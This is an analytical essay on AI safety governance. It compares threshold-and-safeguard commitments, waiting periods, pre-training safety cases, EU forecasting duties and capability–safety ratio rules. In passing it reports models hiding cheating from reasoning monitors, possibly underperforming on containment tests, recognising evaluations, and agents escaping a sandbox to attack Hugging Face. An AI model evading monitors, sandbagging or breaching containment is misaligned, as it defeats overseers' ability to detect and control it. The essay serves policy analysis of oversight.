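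Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to review and reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between annual approvals. If it doubled every 89 days, it would grow about 17-fold.

Anthropic would also test its models' capabilities more often than that. But those tests measured whether a model had come close to the next threshold, so they might not show that a model still below it had become able to defeat an existing safeguard.

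How quickly an approval goes out of date depends on what the safeguard is meant to stop. Security for model weights has to stop human attackers, who improve fairly slowly, although AI may now help them improve faster. A sandbox or monitor has to work against the model itself, so every increase in the model's capability raises C and may also lower T. The developer can then fall behind even if its engineers do nothing wrong.

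Monitoring safeguards are especially likely to be met on paper while readiness lags. The Stack reports that the UK AI Security Institute agreed with OpenAI that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen models keep cheating while leaving the cheating out of their written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its monitor finds something suspicious, the model may learn to hide the evidence instead of behaving better. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when the monitor flags it. This gives the model less reason to hide what it does, but it leaves some bad behaviour unpunished in training.

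OpenAI tries to keep its approvals current by continuously attacking its own containment. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents OpenAI has isolated them from. This is better than an annual review because the test becomes harder as the models improve. The test would be less reliable if a model deliberately underperformed, or if a model in training became more capable than the ones running it.

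OpenAI also checks for mistakes by its monitors. Where it uses a quick first screen to select suspicious activity, it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity the screen did not select for closer review. If reviewers found three real problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the screen had missed about 60. The estimate would be rough and would leave out anything the reviewers also failed to recognise, but it measures whether the safeguard still works, which OpenAI could not learn just by confirming that it is switched on.

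### If readiness lags, were the safeguards really met?

A defender of the thesis can reply that if a developer in these cases wasn't ready, it hadn't met its safeguards, and the rule required it to wait. On this view, the fault lies with the developer, not with the pairing of thresholds and safeguards.

This works when a framework defines its safeguards by their outcome. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. A monitor that no longer detects dangerous behaviour does not minimise the risk, even if OpenAI approved it last year and it still runs as designed. Under an outcome standard, S in principle falls whenever T does.

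A company can comply with a framework's list of security measures without being ready. SaferAI scored Amazon highest for describing its security measures, at 74 per cent, because Amazon filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. A company could have all of these measures in place and still lose its model weights to an employee with access to them.

G42 took the opposite approach and scored 90 per cent for stating what its security must achieve. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so some caution about this score is reasonable. At the relevant level, it must be highly unlikely that anyone malicious, including a state-sponsored group, could obtain the weights. This standard describes safety better, but it is much harder to tell whether G42 has met it.

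Most standards combine a required outcome with criteria for showing that it has been met. Anthropic's security standard required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights, and then listed criteria for showing this. One criterion was to develop plans for auditing the security programme. As worded, a company could meet that criterion before anyone had audited anything.

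Requirements worded as outcomes also leave some of the gaps open, because they apply only to the activities, attackers and harms that a framework names. A requirement to minimise risk before deployment does not clearly cover a test run before deployment, and Anthropic narrowed its required outcome by changing which attackers counted.

The definition of harm can be just as important. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it did far less damage than that. OpenAI could therefore argue that its safeguards had kept the risk of severe harm low enough, even though hundreds of its agents had attacked another company. It could not have argued this if the safeguards had been judged against an outcome such as "no agent reaches the internet without permission",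 which the models would have breached in May.

### What outcome wording costs

An auditor can inspect a company's system to confirm that it encrypts its model weights. But someone has to attack a safeguard many times to confirm that it achieves a given outcome, and the number of attacks needed grows quickly as the standard becomes stricter.

SaferAI gives a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent as an example of a measurable target. No company had set such a target. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 for a limit of one in 10,000.

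Even a safeguard that passes its test may not stop a persistent attacker. If a safeguard fails 1 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 500 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Testers would need to measure how much harm a persistent attacker could do before the company stopped them. This would be more relevant, but much more expensive.

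Anthropic gave a similar reason for not setting a pass mark for its own red-teaming. The right mark would depend on other things, including how well the company monitors its systems and how quickly it responds to a jailbreak. This is a fair objection to a fixed limit for one safeguard. But Anthropic's standard also required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the whole system was operating within the accepted level of risk, and a company can do that without relying on a single number.

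Nobody can directly test the risk of catastrophic harm by running thousands of trials to see how often a model causes mass deaths, and years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of whether the annual risk was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. OpenAI did not state what probability of severe harm it would accept, so "sufficiently minimize" sets no numerical threshold that anyone could check, even in theory.

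Commitments worded as outcomes are hard to enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator can easily make a case against a company that doesn't use the encryption its framework requires. But if the framework requires "sufficient" safeguards and the company judged its safeguards sufficient, the regulator has to show that the judgement was wrong, probably with evidence that the company controls. A strict outcome standard may therefore protect the public less than a mediocre list of specific measures if nobody outside the company can test whether the standard is met.

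Developers can track intermediate outcomes that are easier to observe than a catastrophe. OpenAI already has several, including how quickly its monitors raise an alert, how soon a person responds and how long Control Room takes to stop a model. Outside assessors could stage incidents without warning and publish how often and how quickly OpenAI detected them, so that having a monitor installed would not be enough to pass.

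The staged incidents would have to keep changing. If they always resembled the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could become very good at catching that attack while its models learned to do something else.

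## Would a rule that names relative speed do better?

A rule that compared how fast capability and safety advance could expose neglected safety work long before a model reached a threshold, if someone could measure both speeds. Leaders of the main companies already describe the problem this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay that safety work was falling further behind, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports.

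Neither of them quantified the gap. But by the end of 2026 their companies had tried or proposed several rules that go beyond the usual if-then pairing, and the European Union's code of practice contains related duties.

### Waiting periods between models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend that wait, and Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction under control.

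If each model takes 60 days to produce the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days, an increase of 23 per cent. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens it to 135 days, an increase of 125 per cent. The same wait causes a larger percentage increase when the cycle is shorter.

| Time for one model to yield the next | Cycle with a 14-day wait | Cycle with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
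| 180 days | 8% longer | 42% longer |
| 60 days | 23% longer | 2.25 times as long |
| 20 days | 70% longer | 4.75 times as long |

This is useful in a rule about self-improvement, because a 75-day wait would allow no more than about five generations a year even if AI could eventually build its successor in an afternoon.

These figures assume that capability research stops during the wait, but the company can continue it with its previous model. Suppose the new model makes research twice as fast, so that work taking 60 days with the new model would take 120 with the old one. In a 14-day wait, the old model does about 12 per cent of the work, and the whole cycle takes 67 days instead of 74. With a 75-day wait, the cycle takes about 98 days instead of 135. The cycle never takes more than 120 days, because the old model would finish the work by then.

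A waiting period limits absolute speed, regardless of how safety work is progressing. Suppose a safety team needs 100 days to understand and secure each new generation of models. On a 74-day cycle, the team falls another 26 days behind with each generation, and on a 135-day cycle it finishes 35 days early. If models become harder to monitor and the team needs 160 days, even the 135-day cycle is too short, but the rule stays the same. If the team needs only 40 days, both waiting periods delay research for no safety benefit.

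One part of Anthropic's rule does favour safety directly. Once Anthropic has cleared a new model for internal use, staff may use it for security, alignment and safety work during the 14 days. This gives safety researchers a head start of up to two weeks with the best model. How much this helps depends on how much of their work the model can do.

The exemption is also the easiest way to satisfy the rule on paper. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it safer and more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary research as alignment work. It could also decide that a modest improvement doesn't advance the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Amodei's essay suggests an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety work. But the essay doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the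 jobs that used the new model.

Anthropic could fix the second problem easily. OpenAI's Control Room already requires approval for each research job before a model can respond, and a similar system could block capability jobs until the wait was over. Someone would still have to decide which jobs counted as capability work.

An agency that could extend the wait could also consider safety. If it based extensions on how well people understood the new model, the waiting period would become a rule about relative speed. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that this makes the regulator a single point of failure, and that Amodei says nothing about how to hold its officials accountable. He also fears that rules for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from newcomers. Both objections grow stronger as the agency gains discretion, and it would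 need discretion to judge safety.

### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic's decision to move pre-training of its next model from November to January comes closer to comparing capability with safety. The delay will last at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. Because the delay comes before a training run, it can hold back capability whether or not a model has reached a threshold.

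Anthropic used the time to shift its work toward safety. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. This could speed up safety work and slow capability work, since the people joining safety projects stop working on capability. Before adopting significant new training methods, Anthropic was also assessing whether they would make models harder to monitor. A method that did so might raise C and lower T at once, and a test of capability alone would miss the drop in T.

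The delay ends when Anthropic itself is satisfied. Anthropic reported that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that count doesn't show how many remain. A second team could help estimate the remainder by searching independently. If it found 1,000 issues and the first team had already found 900 of them, the first search probably caught about 90 per cent of all issues and missed roughly 2,000. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same difficult flaws. Even so, the estimate would give Anthropic a measure of readiness to compare with a target set in advance.

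Outsiders can't easily tell how long the delay was. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. But it notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus of 26 October, that it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Companies face legal risk for false statements in a prospectus, so the blog accepts that there was some delay.

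Anthropic made that disclosure two weeks before it determined that it had met its research-acceleration threshold. If the disclosure was about the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes, meeting the threshold cannot have caused the delay, although the company may have expected to reach the threshold soon. Anthropic held back a training run because its leaders judged that safety needed more time. A rule about relative speed should achieve this, but a company can also do it without a rule.

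Six weeks is short in absolute terms. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 27 per cent in that time. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that extended such a delay could soon lose its place, so it has a reason to be satisfied too easily, as it does under a stop clause.

### A safety case before each training run

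In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers assemble the evidence for safety before training, in a form that others in the company can challenge. Under its guidelines, the evidence should cover the model's alignment, the systems that contain it and the monitoring that would reveal bad behaviour. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The company should also record dissenting views and remaining risks.

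This measures whether a run's safeguards are good enough for the model the run will produce. It would apply to every frontier run it covers, so a company couldn't neglect safety for years while its models stayed below a threshold. It would not penalise speed, since even a very rapid series of runs could go ahead if the evidence was ready.

Arguing for the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet is difficult. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. An engineer making such a case for an aircraft can test the aircraft, but before a training run a developer can test only earlier models and smaller runs, and must then argue that the results will hold for a more capable model.

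In August, OpenAI relied on evidence from smaller runs before restarting its largest one. Such evidence could mislead if a dangerous ability or habit appeared only in the larger run, or if the smaller models behaved well because they recognised the tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. OpenAI responds to this in its guidelines by asking developers to track such recognition and set levels that would block a run.

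The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the pre-training before it or the deployment after it, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A developer could therefore follow them fully and still run pre-training, the stage Pachocki particularly expects AI to speed up, without a safety case.

A company could meet the requirement on paper by writing something under every heading. Mowshowitz worries about this habit of listing known risks, and doubts that even full compliance would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. For example, a safety case written in June, before the July attack on Hugging Face, could have truthfully said that OpenAI had validated its sandbox and that the test had no approved route to the internet. It would have looked complete because nobody had thought of the flaws the models later found.

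Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff to those who can block a run, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He also wants companies to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give later safety cases much better evidence, because blocked attempts show how often the company depends on its last safeguard.

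OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That fairly describes the state of the science, but an aspiration doesn't limit relative speed, because a run can proceed even when its safety case is weak. The requirement would become binding if a failed case stopped the run and someone with no stake in the schedule could decide that the case had failed.

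### Forecasts and margins in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to estimate how soon capability will advance, which is one half of the comparison between speeds. Each company divides every serious risk into tiers, most of them defined by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier will need. It must then estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain the assumptions behind it.

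The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people or models get around. In terms of the earlier illustration, the forecast estimates the warning time, and the margin protects against some of the ways S can overstate T.

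The comparison would also need a forecast of when the safeguards will be ready. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of reaching the next tier within nine months, and its safeguards will take nine months to build. Its own figures then imply a 40 per cent chance that capability will arrive first. A regulator could require the company to keep that chance below, say, 10 per cent, by building the safeguards sooner or slowing its research. The code sets no such limit, so even if a forecast shows that safety is falling behind, no one has to act until the risks are unacceptable or about to become so.

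A company can satisfy the forecasting duty with a range too wide to be useful for planning, such as "between six months and five years", which will usually turn out to be right. Regulators could discourage this by publishing old forecasts alongside the actual outcomes, but a company crosses so few tiers that it would take years to judge its record. Honest forecasters can also be wrong in the same direction, as several were about Anthropic's acceleration in 2026.

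The margin is easier to connect to speed, because capability grows more between assessments when progress is faster. A margin that was generous at one rate may be too small at a faster one. The code leaves the company to judge what margin is appropriate, so a company that never updated its estimate of capability growth could keep a margin that no longer protected anyone.

### Comparing the two rates directly

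A ratio rule would go further and limit how much faster capability may grow than safety. The 45-degree line described earlier is the purest example, but it needs a unit for each axis. Pachocki's November proposal offers the most developed candidate for the capability axis, which is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI tracks this on text and code it keeps out of training, and a lower number means better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports some of the values.

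| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities emerged in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | OpenAI expects new abilities but does not know what they will be |

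Perplexity has two advantages over a threshold that names a particular ability. It could trigger a limit before anyone knew which ability was coming. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes instead that developers name each dangerous ability and prepare a very demanding test closely tied to it. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as hard as making a weapon of mass destruction. Such a test gives much more information about a known danger, but it can't detect an ability that nobody listed. Perplexity also avoids the question that troubled METR and Anthropic, since a model's score is the same whether people or AI did the research that improved it.

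But the score is a poor measure of capability. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08, and a drop of 0.04 below 0.8 was enough for OpenAI's models to start doing original mathematics. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in capability as the score nears its lowest possible value, which is unknown. He also acknowledges that the score misses progress made after pre-training, including the large gains from step-by-step reasoning.

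That omission would have made a ratio rule ineffective for most of the past three years. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they are almost three years apart and reasoning models arrived in between. A developer required to match its safety work to its improvement in perplexity could have complied while doing almost no safety work in that period. Some of the flatness may come from changes in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Adjusting the older figures for those changes, as economists do with old data series, might help, but it could not recover gains that perplexity doesn't measure.

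Companies also can't compare their scores yet because they use different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the results not directly comparable. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An independent body could solve both problems by running every model on the same secret set of text, if companies gave it access.

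The safety side of the proposal is much less developed. Pachocki suggests that one milestone might be a successor to today's methods for monitoring models' written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

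OpenAI has also proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve or as people's own abilities grow. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. This limit would address a danger that a capability–safety ratio could miss, but OpenAI gives no unit for human abilities either.

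Measures of how far AI has automated research have a related problem, because a single total doesn't show whether capability or safety work is benefiting more. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Separate figures showing that AI led, say, 40 per cent of capability work but only 10 per cent of safety work would be an early sign of trouble. Pachocki expects a similar imbalance, because he thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring but probably not fast enough to match the potential acceleration in pre-training.

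### Three objections to a ratio

Without a common unit for capability and safety, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about which improved faster. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. The safeguard became 1.55 times as good if measured by refusals, but 4.8 times as good if measured by failures, which fell from 41 per cent to 8.5. If capability had doubled between the two models, safety would have fallen behind on the first measure and pulled well ahead on the second.

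Nothing like a market price shows how much a better jailbreak filter is worth compared with stronger protection for model weights. Supporters of a ratio could reply that price indexes also combine unlike things and that governments rely on them, but those indexes have market prices for comparing goods. An outside body could fix the safety measures and how much each counts before seeing any results, but it would still have no equivalent of market prices to base those choices on.

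A developer could also game the ratio by improving whichever safety score is easiest to improve. Suppose two of three safeguards become four times as good and the third doesn't improve. The average improvement is threefold, so the developer passes even if capability has doubled, but an attacker or a misaligned model may need to get past only the third safeguard. Requiring every safeguard to improve as fast as capability would prevent this. The rule would then set a separate requirement for each danger, which is close to an ordinary pairing.

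The most serious objection is that the ratio can look good even when safety starts dangerously far behind. Suppose someone found a common scale on which capability stood at 100 and safety at 20. If capability grew by 40 per cent a year and safety by 50 per cent, the ratio would improve every year. Safety would still need about 23 years to catch up, and the gap would grow for the first 20 of them. A rule based on the ratio can also be too strict. A developer whose safeguards were already far better than its models required would have to stop if it went a year without improving them.

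A rule could deal with this by requiring safety to reach the necessary level before the ratio limit applies, but that requirement is C ≤ S again. The ratio would then work best as a warning that prompts outsiders to look more closely at a company whose safety work has slowed. Staying within the ratio limit would not by itself give the company permission to continue.

### How the rules handle misses and false alarms

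The table below applies each rule to the false alarm and the miss from the earlier two-by-two table.

| Rule | Fast progress, but safety keeps up | Safety lags below the threshold | Easiest way to satisfy it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold paired with safeguards | Work continues | Nothing happens yet | Require less of the safeguards |
| Waiting period | Delays work anyway | Slows work by a fixed amount | Call capability work safety work |
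| Delay reviewed against safety progress | Ends after its minimum length | Can hold back the next run | Be satisfied too easily |
| Safety case before each run | Work continues after review | Can hold back the next run | Cover only familiar risks |
| Forecasts and margins | Work continues | Gives a warning, but may not slow anything | Make the forecast vague |
| Ratio of growth rates | Work continues | Slows or stops work | Choose favourable units |

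A false alarm would slow AI unnecessarily. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue that governments should not slow AI lightly, because it could bring new cures and other large benefits. They favour preparing now to slow automated research and deciding later whether to do so. On that view, a fixed wait is the least attractive rule in the table while self-improvement remains limited. Its main appeal is that an inspector can check a date more easily than a claim about alignment.

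Amodei's proposed law includes both rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on self-improvement and pacing the frontier as separate principles, alongside risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The pacing principle would prevent companies from training or deploying models beyond set thresholds without corresponding gains in safety and security. This would give legal force to the ordinary pairing of thresholds with safeguards, but Amodei evidently thinks self-improvement needs a waiting period as well.

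Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the required risk reports but doubts lawmakers can write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reports would have more force if an auditor knew what to look for and could refuse permission to train.

### Using months as the common unit

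Warning time and lead time are both measured in months, so a rule could compare them without inventing a scale for safety. At each review, a developer would forecast when it will reach the next threshold and when the required safeguards will work. If the safeguards were likely to be late, the developer would immediately have to slow capability research or speed up work on the safeguards. This rule combines the forecast in the European code with the condition in an ordinary if-then commitment.

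In the earlier case, the developer has eight months' warning but needs nine months to prepare safeguards. Under the pairing, it works at full speed for eight months and then stops for one. Under the explicit rule, it could work at about 89 per cent of full speed for nine months and reach the threshold just as the safeguards are ready. Capability passes the threshold on the same date either way, but the slower pace avoids a sudden halt with a rival close behind, when Painter expected the pressure to break the rule to be greatest.

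The explicit rule and the pairing differ more when neglect means the safeguards will take 18 months and the threshold is 14 months away. The pairing doesn't yet require the developer to do anything, but the explicit rule would require it to hire more safety staff or slow to 78 per cent of its current pace now. The explicit rule would also respond when AI research accelerated, because the next forecast would show less warning time.

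Slowing early can sacrifice progress unnecessarily. If safeguards expected to take nine months were ready in seven, the developer would have slowed down for nothing, whereas the pairing would have let it continue at full speed. The forecasts can also be wrong or dishonest, and a developer can still shorten the lead time by lowering its standards for safeguards. Outside assessors could limit this by comparing each estimate with how long similar safeguards took to build and test.

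They would have no such record for the strongest safeguards, whose lead time nobody knows. A cautious rule would treat an unknown lead time as longer than the warning time and require an immediate slowdown. A company could avoid the slowdown just by writing down a date.
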